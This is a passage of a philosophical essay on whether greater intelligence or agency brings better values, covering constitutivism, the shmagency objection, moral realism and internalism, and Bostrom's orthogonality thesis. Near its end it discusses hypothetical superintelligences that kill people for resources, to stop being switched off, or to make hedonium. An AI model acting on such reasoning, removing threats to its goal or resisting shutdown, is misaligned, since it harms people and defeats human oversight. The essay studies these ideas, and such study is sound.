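J. David Velleman's theory requires less. He holds that action aims at making sense to the person who performs it. A man who walks into the kitchen and forgets why he came will usually stop, because he no longer understands what he is doing. When he remembers that he wanted tea, he can go on. People tend to do what they can make sense of, given their desires, habits and ideas about themselves, and Velleman takes these considerations to be their reasons.

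This can favour morality indirectly. We live among people who are also trying to understand themselves and us, and it is easier to make sense of one's life if others can too. A swindler, unlike an honest trader, has to maintain one story for his victims and another for himself. But he can understand himself perfectly well as a swindler, and his own sudden generosity might puzzle him. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics accordingly describes Velleman as deriving pressures that encourage a moral way of life, which is a weaker result than deriving morality itself.

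If agency requires very little, such as being able to act for a reason, then almost everyone we would call an agent has it, but few moral rules follow. A richer conception supports more rules, but it is easier to imagine a capable being who does not fit it. Sharon Street, who accepts a minimal conception, thinks that even a fully coherent agent could value almost anything. Evan Tiffany has argued that constitutivists switch between the two conceptions, using the minimal one to show that nobody can opt out and a richer one to derive the norms. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, thinks this objection begs the question, since Korsgaard denies that any weaker form of agency matters here. His reply is fair only if Korsgaard's argument for the richer form succeeds.

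### The shmagency objection

David Enoch objects to the whole strategy. He asks why anyone should be an agent, even if Korsgaard or Velleman is right about what agency involves. In a passage quoted in Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Enoch imagines someone who says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim or commitment the constitutivist says all agents have.

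Enoch compares agency to chess. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is correct, but they do not show that anyone ought to make it. If the building is about to collapse, the players should stop playing and leave. The correct move matters to someone only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks that the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists cannot derive that reason from those norms.

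Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it covers everything people do intentionally, so playing chess, leaving the game and taking up another are all exercises of agency. Second, a chess player can stop playing to consider whether to continue, but someone who considers whether to go on being an agent is still exercising agency by weighing reasons. A sceptic who argues that he is indifferent to agency therefore undermines his own position. Velleman similarly holds that someone who lacks the aim of action is not engaged in practical reasoning, so he cannot demand reasons for anything.

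Enoch objects that "You inescapably do this" no more implies "You should do this" than "You actually do this" does. He adds that the sceptic need not be a real opponent whom constitutivists can catch being inconsistent, because the sceptic only represents a problem in their theory. Leffler defends Ferrero against the first objection by arguing that Ferrero uses inescapability only to stop the sceptic from getting outside agency, not to explain why agency's norms have authority. But constitutivists still need such an explanation.

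Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, denies that agency is inescapable. People escape it temporarily when they fall asleep and permanently when they die. A person must exercise agency to leave it on purpose, but Silverstein argues that this doesn't make it inescapable. He must also do something in his office, such as standing up, to leave it, and he can still leave.

Silverstein then separates two situations in which someone might ask whether to be an agent. A soldier who wonders whether to throw himself on a grenade is already an agent, so the norms of agency apply to his question. They may even require him to end his agency, without losing their authority. But Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense when it concerns a being that is not an agent, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to act. On Korsgaard's and Velleman's theories, squirrels do things,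 but never for reasons, so they have no reason to do anything. If a shmagent cannot act for reasons either, constitutivists have left no question about its reasons unanswered.

This is plausible for squirrels. To test it on more capable beings, Leffler imagines intelligent, well-informed Martians who weigh facts and reach conclusions about what to do. Their behaviour comes entirely from their beliefs and desires, and universal principles have no role in their psychology, so on Korsgaard's theory they are not agents. Yet when a Martian takes a coat because it is cold outside, the cold seems to be its reason. The Martian could also ask whether to become an agent of Korsgaard's kind, and the answer would matter to it, because becoming one would subject it to new norms.

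Leffler concludes that constitutivism explains some reasons at most, and is probably false even for human beings, since we should want one explanation for all reasons. A constitutivist can refuse to call the Martians' considerations reasons, but Leffler replies that we may call them "shmeasons" and they will still serve the same function. Korsgaard's better reply is that the Martians are impossible as he describes them, because any being that really deliberates must step back from its desires and so needs principles. She then has to show that those principles must be ones that everyone could accept, and the Mafioso example has already made that part of her argument doubtful.

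Even if Korsgaard is right about agency, constitutivism may not help us predict how a capable being will behave when we do not know its values. We might watch it solve every problem we set it and still not know whether it was an agent or a Martian. If it was a Martian, her argument would give us no reason to expect it to respect anyone, however capable it was.

### Whether more agency brings more morality

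Even if agency commits every agent to morality, a being with more agency need not have better values. Agency might work like citizenship, where everyone who qualifies has the same duties. Gewirth thinks it does, although he also uses a principle that seems to imply otherwise.

Gewirth's Principle of Proportionality states that when a quality justifies having certain rights, and the quality varies in the relevant respect, the rights vary in proportion to it. Gewirth uses it to give partial rights to children, foetuses, animals and people with severe mental disabilities. Suppose a normal adult needs 100 units of the abilities involved in agency. A child with 40 units would have some of the adult's rights but not all. By the same reasoning, someone with 300 units might seem entitled to three times as many. Arval Morris accused Gewirth of an "elitist conception of human rights" because Gewirth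 makes rights depend on how much agency a human being has.

Gewirth denies that superior abilities bring superior rights. An agent claims rights because he has purposes he wants to fulfil, not because he is good at fulfilling them, and having such purposes "is an absolute quality, not varying in degree". A brilliant general may have far more practical ability than a shop assistant, but both have purposes in the same sense. To Gewirth, a full agent is anyone who can control his behaviour by unforced choice, knowing the relevant circumstances, in pursuit of purposes he regards as good. He thinks all normal human beings meet this condition.

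This makes it harder to see why ability should matter below the threshold. Beyleveld argues that it does not, at least not in the way Gewirth thinks. People can waive the rights in Gewirth's argument, as a patient does when she consents to surgery. Only full agents can do this, so partial agents have none of these rights, and extra ability does not give full agents more of them.

In *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000) give a different reason for our duties to beings that seem to be only partly agents. Nobody can observe another being's mind directly, so we can't be certain that such a being is not an agent. Treating an agent as a mere thing would violate its rights, while treating a thing as an agent would only restrict us unnecessarily. They conclude that we should treat anything that behaves fully like an agent as one, and protect other beings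 in proportion to the probability that they are agents, judged by the abilities they display. On this account, a being's degree of apparent agency is evidence about whether it has rights, but further ability makes no difference once the being behaves fully like an agent.

Gewirth's threshold is not secure, because his argument that all agents have equal rights can be challenged. A dissertation that shares the title of his book, *Reason and Morality*, argues that he has not ruled out more restrictive grounds for claiming rights, so rights could still be unequal. For example, a gifted agent could claim basic rights because he is an agent and additional rights because he is gifted. He would not have to accept that he would have no rights without his gifts, so Gewirth's argument against basing rights on cleverness would not refute him. He would still need to show why his gifts justify additional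 rights, but he would not contradict himself by failing to do so.

Even if gifted agents had extra rights or higher moral status, that would not show that they had better values. Capability has a clearer effect on duties. Gewirth's principle requires agents to help others when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves, and a doctor at the scene of an accident can usually help more than other passers-by. A being that could cure most diseases would have many such duties, but it might not fulfil any of them.

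Korsgaard's theory better suits the view that values improve with agency. If a person becomes an agent by unifying herself, she can do this more or less well. Someone who acts on one impulse after another is barely an agent, while someone who lives by principles is more fully one. If those principles must be acceptable to everyone, the fullest agent will also be the most moral.

On Korsgaard's account, greater agency implies better values only because her measure of agency already includes moral conduct. A man who devotes years to driving a minority out of his country is highly unified, by the signs an observer could check without judging his cause. Korsgaard would have to say that he is less of an agent than he appears, because his victims could not accept the principle he acts on. We would then have to assess his values before we could measure his agency, and a definition of intelligence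 that requires good goals has the same fault.

### How agents can act badly

The man's campaign raises a further problem for constitutivists, who must explain how bad action is possible. If a player moves a rook diagonally, she has stopped playing chess. If moral norms were like the rules for moving pieces, anyone who violated them would have stopped acting, so there would be no bad actions to blame anyone for.

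According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, constitutivists answer that a thing can be subject to a standard without meeting it. A heart that pumps badly is still a heart, because pumping blood is what hearts are for. Likewise, a cruel action can be a defective action. In chess, too, a player who exposes her king to an easy checkmate has made a legal move, but a bad one, because she is trying to win.

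This answer is reasonable, but it means that the norms of agency can bind someone who does not follow them. Constitutivists may hold that a person who ignored the norms completely would no longer be an agent. But an agent could still do a great deal of wrong, because someone can follow their principles at home and abandon them at work while remaining an agent, just as a weak chess player can lose every game and still be playing chess.

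A defender of the inference might hope that more capable agents make fewer mistakes of this sort. Kant partly supports this idea. He thought a perfectly rational will would naturally follow the moral law, and that human beings experience the law as a command because they also have inclinations that pull against it. But he did not think intelligence or strength of character alone would bring a person closer to perfection. Early in the *Groundwork*, he remarks that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous and more abominable.

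If wrongdoing involves a contradiction, as Gewirth's theory holds, an agent who is better at finding contradictions should find this one, but finding it may not change how the agent acts. If the burglar follows every step of *Reason and Morality* and agrees that he has been inconsistent, he can give up burglary, but he can also live with the inconsistency. The inconsistencies that a skilled planner has reason to remove are mostly ones that get in his way, such as arranging to be in two places at once, and denying the householder's rights does not get in the way of the burglary.

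## Whether better reasoning leads to moral truth and moral motives

A burglar who notices that his beliefs are inconsistent can shrug and carry on stealing. Many moral realists expect good reasoning to achieve more than consistency. They think it uncovers facts about right and wrong. With a comparative step added, the three premises that Häggström separates give an argument for the inference from intelligence to good values:

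1. There are moral truths.
2. Reasoning beings can know them.
3. Better reasoners know more of them.
4. Whoever knows them is moved by them.
5. So better reasoners have better values.

### From Socrates to superintelligence

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates defends a strong form of the claim about motives, that people do wrong only through ignorance. This view is known as Socratic intellectualism. Socrates rejects the common belief that a man can know what is best and do something else because pleasure overcomes him. He argues that if pleasure is the good, as most people also think, this belief absurdly implies that the man does something bad because good overcame him. Socrates thinks the man instead mistakes a smaller good for a larger one. Pleasures look bigger when they are close, just as objects do, so a drunkard overvalues tonight's wine relative to tomorrow's headache. Someone who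 had mastered the art of measuring pleasures and pains would not make this mistake.

Aristotle objected that Socrates' view, that people who know what is best will do it, conflicts with what we plainly observe. He compared a weak-willed person to a drunk reciting the verses of Empedocles, who says the right words without grasping them. Aristotle thereby partly concedes Socrates' point, since the comparison suggests that a person who fully grasped what they knew would act on it. A more serious problem is that Socrates' art of measuring pleasures and pains concerns the agent's own good. A man could measure his own pleasures perfectly and care nothing for anyone else's. Socrates argues in other dialogues that injustice harms the unjust person, but that is a separate claim, which someone content to live by swindling others will doubt.

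The modern version of the argument comes from Häggström (2018). In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, he asked whether moral realism undermines the expectation that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal. He did not endorse this possibility, and he called the criticisms he had collected "far from conclusive".

An online post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, replaces his strict premises with claims about tendencies. The post argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. A reader commented that the post gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it does not justify the word "likely".

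Intelligence may predict good goals only weakly, even if it predicts true moral belief and true moral belief predicts good goals. Suppose that intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral belief, and that true moral belief has a correlation of 0.5 with good goals. If intelligence affects goals only through moral belief, and the effects are linear, its correlation with good goals is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in how good people's goals are. Intelligence may also affect goals in other ways, for example if clever people are better at making excuses for themselves. If such effects are allowed, the two correlations of 0.5 are compatible with an overall correlation anywhere between −0.5 and 1.

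### Reasons to expect moral knowledge

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. On his account, early humans cared about their relatives and those who returned favours. But when members of a group had to defend their conduct to one another, they could not persuade anyone by saying "It benefits me". A hunter who claimed the most meat because he had made the kill had to allow the same share to the next man who made one. Once people reasoned impartially within the group, they could ask why outsiders should count for less. Singer thinks this reasoning eventually leads to concern for every creature that can suffer.

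Consistency can also narrow people's concern. Suppose a man cares about his tribe but not about foreigners, and finds no relevant difference between them. He could start caring about foreigners, or he could decide that his concern for tribesmen he had never met was sentimental and drop it. He could also hold that everyone ought to favour their own tribe, which is a general principle. To rule out these alternatives, Singer must also claim that no one's interests matter more than anyone else's from an impartial point of view, and that this point of view has authority. Consistency alone does not establish this, so a reasoner would have to recognise it as a moral truth.

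Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and judicial torture, given women the vote and stopped admiring wars of conquest. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that the best explanation for so many changes in the same direction is that people have gradually come to see moral truths.

Wealth, trade, schooling and the influence of powerful liberal countries might explain much of the same trend. The trend is also hard to judge fairly, because people at the end of any long change in values tend to see it as progress. And even if Huemer is right, his evidence concerns whole societies rather than individual reasoners. Aristotle was an exceptionally able thinker, yet he defended slavery. An ordinary schoolchild today knows that slavery is wrong because people argued and campaigned against it before she was born.

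In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that moral learning and general learning are connected within individual minds. If he is right, it would be hard to remove the ethical capacity from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

Much of his evidence comes from small children. An infant depends on the people around her, so to predict what will happen she has to work out what they want and believe, which may differ from her own desires and beliefs. By nine months, infants can infer other people's goals from their behaviour. By the end of the first year, they have begun to tell intentional actions from accidents, which helps with both prediction and blame. In their second year, they help a stranger who is failing at a task, without being encouraged or promised a reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist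 a rule from an authority if they think it harmful or unfair.

Cooperation also helps children to learn. An infant who trusted nobody until she had proof of their reliability would miss the experiences that could provide it. Language works only because enough people use it sincerely. Railton notes that two-year-old humans working alone are said to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, and he attributes much of the later difference to what people achieve together.

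This makes it plausible that human children learn about minds and about morality through overlapping processes. It is weaker evidence that understanding people makes anyone care about them, since a blackmailer also needs to understand what his victim fears. In Railton's description of how an artificial system might respond to ethical considerations, the system models other people's goals and also "accord[s] intrinsic weight" to them, but modeling those goals accurately does not make the system give them that weight.

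Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities may be quite intelligent and do well by exploiting others' trust. He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building and sustaining one. That is a good point about communities, since they would learn little if everyone lied. But an individual can benefit from a community's honesty without being honest, and a being that could learn everything it wanted on its own would not need the community.

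Better reasoners avoid false beliefs as well as finding true ones, so they will accept a moral claim only if it is true. Häggström's example is that the more intelligent someone is, the harder it is for them to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If error theorists are right that no moral claims are true, a perfect reasoner would believe none of them. We therefore cannot expect intelligence to produce moral beliefs without first establishing moral realism, or something close to it.

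### The Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) challenges the realist's claim to moral knowledge. Natural selection has strongly influenced which values people find compelling. For example, ancestors who felt they had reason to look after their children left more descendants than those who did not. Street asks how this influence relates to the moral truths that realists believe in.

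- Suppose there is no relation. Then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to the truth. Street compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes.
- Suppose there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped moral truths survived better. Then the realist has a worse scientific explanation than a simpler one, which is that caring for children leaves more living children whether or not anyone ought to care for them.

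Even when a person reflects carefully, she has to assess a moral belief by comparing it with her other moral beliefs, which selection has also influenced. A more intelligent being that began with our values might only make them more coherent. Street concludes that we should give up realism and accept that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them.

Realists often reply that selection gave people a general ability to reason, which they then used to discover truths of no use to their ancestors, such as those about prime numbers. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek add that selection can hardly explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, so this belief may come from reason. But sympathy for strangers could also have grown out of sympathy for relatives, through habit and a dislike of arbitrary distinctions. The comparison with mathematics is also limited,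 because mathematicians tend to agree about whether a proof works and moral philosophers have no comparable method for settling their disputes.

A machine that learns ethics from human judgements could inherit any distortions evolution introduced into them, even though the machine itself did not evolve. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that evolutionary debunking arguments make it harder even to state what correctly aligning a machine's values would mean.

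### Disagreement among able reasoners

If better reasoners know more moral truths, people who reason about ethics for a living should agree more as they learn more. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% towards deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. When asked whether to push a man off a bridge to save five people from a runaway trolley, 56% said no and 22% said yes. They split almost evenly on whether eating meat is permissible.

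They agreed more about some practical questions. Around three quarters thought capital punishment impermissible, and 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible when there are no special circumstances. These majorities could reflect moral knowledge, or academic philosophers' similar educations and social circles. Bourget and Chalmers found mostly small changes among people who took part in both 2009 and 2020, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

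A realist can reply that even the best philosophers are biased, short of time and ignorant of many relevant facts, and that much better reasoners might agree with one another. The survey cannot rule this out. But if agreement appears only at levels of ability that no human has reached, the realist cannot use human experience as evidence for it.

The following example suggests that the problem may go deeper than human limitations. Ada and Ben each consider two claims:

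- One ought always to do whatever saves the most lives.
- It would be wrong to push the man off the bridge, even to save five.

Ada is 90% confident of the claim about saving lives and 60% confident of the claim about pushing. Ben's figures are the reverse. At first, both treat the claims as independent. Then they notice that the claims conflict, because pushing the man would save the most lives.

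Ada had given a probability of 54% (0.9 × 0.6) to both claims being true, and she must now discard that possibility. The remaining 46% is made up of 36% for only the claim about saving lives being true, 6% for only the claim about pushing being true, and 4% for neither being true. She scales these three figures up so that they total 100%, and Ben does the same with his.

| | Ada before | Ada after | Ben before | Ben after |
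|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the most lives | 90% | 78% | 60% | 13% |
| Wrong to push the man | 60% | 13% | 90% | 78% |

The two reasoners began by accepting the same two claims and reached different conclusions without making a mistake in logic. Neither lacked any information about the trolley. More intelligence would let them do the sum faster, but it would not change the answer.

They might treat each other's intuitions as evidence. If they averaged their results, both would be about 46% confident of each claim, so they would agree without knowing which claim was true. Whether Ada should give Ben's intuitions that much weight depends on how reliable she thinks they are, and she may have no neutral way to check. In the PhilPapers survey, 70% of the philosophers who answered a question about this thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% thought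 they cannot.

The realist may insist that a superior mind would see which claim is correct. Perhaps it would, but if seeing the correct starting points is part of what "better reasoner" means, we cannot tell whether Ada reasons better than Ben until we know whether one should push the man. Skill in science, planning and mathematics would not be enough to show that she does.

Reasoning could still narrow the range of values without reducing it to one. Häggström describes a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, that we picture an agent revising its goals as moving through a space of possible goals. An agent might be able to settle at almost any point in that space, or only at one, prescribed by the true morality. Armstrong also considered that the number of such points might be somewhere in between. In that case, Ada and Ben would reject many confused outlooks and settle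 on different coherent ones, depending on where they started.

Even if all capable minds arrived at the moral truth, people might not welcome the result. Häggström points out that if pleasure is the only good, a superintelligence that knew this would have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). If it acted on that reason, it would kill everyone, even though its values would be better than ours.

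### Reason and passion

In the *Treatise*, David Hume argues that we use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that we act on this knowledge only because we already care about something. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reasoning can still change what a person wants by correcting a mistake. Someone who wants a piece of fruit because it looks delicious will lose interest when she learns that it is rotten. But Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

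If Hume is right, better reasoning improves people's conduct when they have decent aims and false beliefs. A father who beats his children because he thinks it will make them happy adults may stop when he sees evidence that it does the opposite. The same evidence may not stop a father who beats his children because he enjoys it, since he isn't acting on that false belief.

Häggström imagines a machine that wants only to win games of Go and is considering killing everyone to improve its chances. It could correctly conclude that this would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the pleasure in the world, and its reaction might be "Yes, but so what". Häggström admits that his defence of this picture is partly circular, because he assumes that a machine can keep a fixed final goal whatever it learns about morality, which a realist who accepts internalism may deny.

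Hume thought that moral judgements move people to act, and he concluded that they cannot come from reason alone. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about the difficulty this creates. Three claims are each attractive but hard to combine: moral judgements are beliefs about facts, they necessarily motivate the people who make them, and beliefs motivate no one without a separate desire. The argument from better reasoning depends on moral judgements being beliefs that motivate, so its defenders have to reject the third claim, which is Hume's.

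Some philosophers think moral understanding can motivate a person without a separate desire. John McDowell argues that a kind person who sees that a friend is upset needs no additional desire in order to help, because seeing the situation as a kind person does already involves being moved. This fits our experience of kind people. It is less clear that an unkind person misses something that a kind person sees, since he may know all about the friend's distress and not care.

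Other realists keep Hume's view of beliefs and give up internalism instead. On their view, a capable being might still want to do what is right, but not because it is intelligent.

Conditional forms of internalism do not help the argument much either. If the condition is being psychologically normal, it probably means normal for human beings, and a very different mind need not meet it. If the condition is being practically rational, "rational" could mean being excellent at choosing means to one's ends, but rationality in that sense gives no reason to expect moral motives. If "rational" includes being moved by moral judgements, the internalist's claim is true by definition, but it is still an open question whether highly intelligent beings are rational in that sense.

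*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives two accounts, in a footnote, of how moral judgment is linked to motivation. On the stronger account, judging something wrong gives an ideally rational agent a decisive reason not to make it one of her final aims. The weaker account says only that a sufficiently rational agent will have some motivation to avoid it. The author accepts that other motives could outweigh this one, so even a perfectly rational and intelligent agent might not be moral. For example, a man who is slightly reluctant to poison his uncle but strongly wants to inherit the house fits the weaker account, and he may still poison him.

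Conflicts between a being's moral and non-moral motives might also leave it unable to act. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, thinks this is a realistic possibility for a superintelligence.

### What internalism predicts

Dung grants even the strongest form of internalism for the sake of discussion, but holds that it is not enough to support the argument. He takes this form of internalism to be a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens when an intelligent mind studies ethics.

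Suppose a fishing club defines an "angler" as someone who has caught a fish. Every angler has necessarily caught a fish, but the definition does not make the next person who buys a rod any more likely to catch one. If he fails, the club will not call him an angler. Strong internalists treat the indifferent professor of ethics in the same way. They may hold that she uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, or that she lacks full competence with moral words.

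Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that its statement did not express a sincere moral judgement. It does not rule out such a machine, and Dung writes that this "is not comforting".

His reply shows that "knows moral truths" is ambiguous. The phrase might mean being able to give correct, well-argued answers to moral questions. In that case, we can reasonably expect better reasoners to know more moral truths, at least if realism is true, but they may not be moved by them. If knowing a moral truth requires being moved by it, the claim about motives is true by definition, but we no longer have a reason to expect better reasoners to have this knowledge. The argument is convincing only if the phrase changes meaning partway through.

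McDowell could answer that the amoral professor's failure is a failure of understanding, so a being that understood everything would not share it. Dung thinks that, on the usual internalist accounts, her judgements are disqualified because they don't influence her motives, which has nothing to do with her intelligence. McDowell's view is harder to dismiss because it treats moral sensitivity as a way of knowing. But someone would still have to show that this sensitivity comes with the abilities we normally measure when we call someone intelligent. In a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, Bostrom allows that moral facts might move anyone who fully understood them, but he argues that an agent could be flawless at achieving its goals and still lack a faculty needed for that understanding.

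### Counting philosophers

The premises of the argument have considerable support among specialists. In the PhilPapers figures that Dung cites, 65.35% of metaethicists favor realism and 41.18% favor internalism, while 44.80% favor externalism. Multiplying the shares for realism and internalism gives about 27%, but this is not a sound estimate of the chance that both views are true.

The shares measure how many people held a view, though, not how likely it is to be true, and they can change while the truth stays the same. Among all the philosophers who answered, internalism led externalism by 41.0% to 39.3%. In the group of departments that Bourget and Chalmers could compare over time, internalism led in 2009 and externalism led in 2020. They do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. Only 23% of the philosophers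 they invited completed the survey, and 228 of those listed metaethics as a specialism.

Multiplying the figures would be a mistake even if each were a probability, because it assumes that a person's view about realism is unrelated to her view about internalism. Dung sees a link between realism and externalism, which we would expect because realism, internalism and Hume's view of motivation conflict. The two shares alone are compatible with anything from about 7% to 41% of metaethicists accepting both realism and internalism. If half of the internalists were realists, for example, about 21% of metaethicists would accept both.

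These figures also don't cover everything the argument requires. The survey covered internalism in general, so the 41.18% may include many people who accept only a conditional form. It had no question on moral scepticism, which Dung says has only a minor role in current debates. Realism and internalism could both be true without better reasoners knowing more moral truths.

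## Thought experiments about capable minds with bad or trivial goals

If high capability guaranteed good values, a brilliant being with bad values would be impossible. Some historical figures seem to be counterexamples. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, lists scientists who behaved evilly, including Shirō Ishii, a Japanese army doctor who ran lethal experiments on prisoners. A defender of the guarantee can reply that Ishii was not intelligent enough for it to apply. Philosophers can avoid this reply by imagining minds without Ishii's intellectual limits and asking whether the description is contradictory.

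### Three imagined minds

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he would choose agony the next day over a mild headache on Wednesday, even though he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt.

Parfit thinks the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because the day on which a pain comes is no reason to ignore it. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man need not be unintelligent. He could be superb at prediction and planning, and use those skills to move all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Because he harms only himself, the example separates intelligence from sensible concerns without raising moral questions.

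Ancient historians describe the Roman emperor Caligula as cruel and erratic. Allan Gibbard imagines an "ideally coherent Caligula" who is cruel but perfectly consistent. He aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible, he knows all the ordinary facts, and none of his preferences conflict. If he is possible, a being can have coherent preferences and true beliefs about the world without having good values.

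Philosophers who accept that this Caligula is possible still disagree about what is wrong with him. Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so he would have no reason to stop torturing people, although everyone else would have reason to prevent him. A moral realist can say that he has an excellent reason to stop but fails to respond to it, though on both views he continues.

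Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. It bears people no ill will, but it would have reason to kill them, because they contain atoms it could use and might try to switch it off. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives a powerful agent reasons to acquire resources and remove threats, so even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could be dangerous.

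*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) asks the reader to imagine pleading for her life with the paperclip maximiser. If it meant to kill her because of an arithmetic mistake, she could save herself by pointing out the mistake. Otherwise, it would be interested only in the argument that sparing her would eventually lead to more paperclips.

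### Whether anyone can really conceive of them

Many people feel that a very intelligent machine could not have such a trivial goal, and some say that a machine that did would be irrational. Bostrom can agree, because his claim is about skill at achieving goals, and calling the machine irrational would not make it any less skilled.

A more serious reply is that we only seem to be imagining these minds. A child can imagine a mathematician discovering the largest prime number, although Euclid proved that there isn't one. The story of Caligula may hide a similar contradiction. Perhaps nobody could fully understand what pain is like without wanting to prevent it, in which case an all-knowing torturer would be impossible.

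However, we have a proof in the case of prime numbers, whereas the two sides dispute whether Caligula's understanding of pain would make him want to prevent it. Until someone establishes that link, the reply shows only that the thought experiment could be misleading.

Miller and colleagues think the feeling of absurdity comes from our limited experience. The only highly intelligent minds we have met are human, and they evolved under similar pressures, so we call a goal reasonable only if we can picture a sane person having it. Bostrom makes the same point with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different to us, but their brains were almost identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

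Whether a paperclip maximiser feels possible or impossible to us, the feeling comes from the same limited experience, which is a good reason to distrust it.

*The Obliqueness Thesis*, an online essay by Jessica Taylor, discusses an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that depends less on our feelings about strange minds. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. So planning to make paperclips does not require an unusual kind of thinking, and a machine could presumably do the same planning without the offer. The argument makes the machine's abilities easy to conceive, but it does not show that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake, because in the story we want the money.

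### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a general claim about how intelligence and goals can be combined. He writes that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that if we plotted intelligence and final goals on the two perpendicular axes of a graph, more or less every point would represent an agent that could in principle exist.

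His main argument is that an intelligent agent searches for the plan that best achieves its goal, and this kind of search can serve any goal. A navigation app, for example, can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver wants to rob.

An obvious objection is that an intelligent agent would form moral beliefs that changed what it wanted. If Hume was right about motivation, this objection fails. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and suggests three ways this could happen:

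- The agent might have some other desire that is strong enough to override its moral motives.
- High intelligence might not bring the beliefs that motivate.
- An intelligent system might be so unlike a human mind that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Bostrom does not prove that any of these is possible for a superintelligence, but refuting the thesis requires ruling out all three.

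The phrase "more or less" in Bostrom's formulation allows for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent could not function as an intelligent being if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He therefore defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

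Armstrong starts with AIXI, an ideal reward-maximiser that would pursue any reward it was given. No real computer could run AIXI, so he then imagines a being with AIXI's impossible resources that wants to achieve some goal G in our world and designs a practical machine to pursue it. If the design would work, the machine is possible even though its designer isn't, because whether a machine works doesn't depend on who designed it.

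Someone who thinks that no efficient real-world agent could have goal G must therefore accept several other claims, including these:

- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to build such an agent.
- A human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and vast resources.
- No system of rewards could train an intelligent agent to pursue G.
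- No evolutionary pressures could produce such an agent.
- A human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong and thinks the one about a society achieving G contradicts everything we know about human nature. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people made enough paperclips, governments would probably become very good at producing them.

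That example has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, since the governments would want to survive and would make paperclips only as a means to that. The claims about designers are harder to accept. A person who believes that intelligence guarantees good values may agree that engineers could build an excellent paperclip-making machine, but insist that it would change its goal once it understood ethics. She must then hold that no engineer could prevent this change, because otherwise intelligence would not guarantee good values. Armstrong shows how much she has to believe, though he does not prove her wrong.

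### Possible, no harder to build, or uncorrelated

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- **Possible:** highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any goal.
- **No harder to build:** giving an intelligent agent one goal is no harder than giving it another, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself.
- **Uncorrelated:** among the agents that actually exist, intelligence tells us nothing about goals.

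Suppose a carmaker can paint any model any colour at the same cost. A red family car is then possible, and it is no harder to make than a grey one. But if people who buy sports cars usually ask for red, a car's speed is still evidence of its colour.

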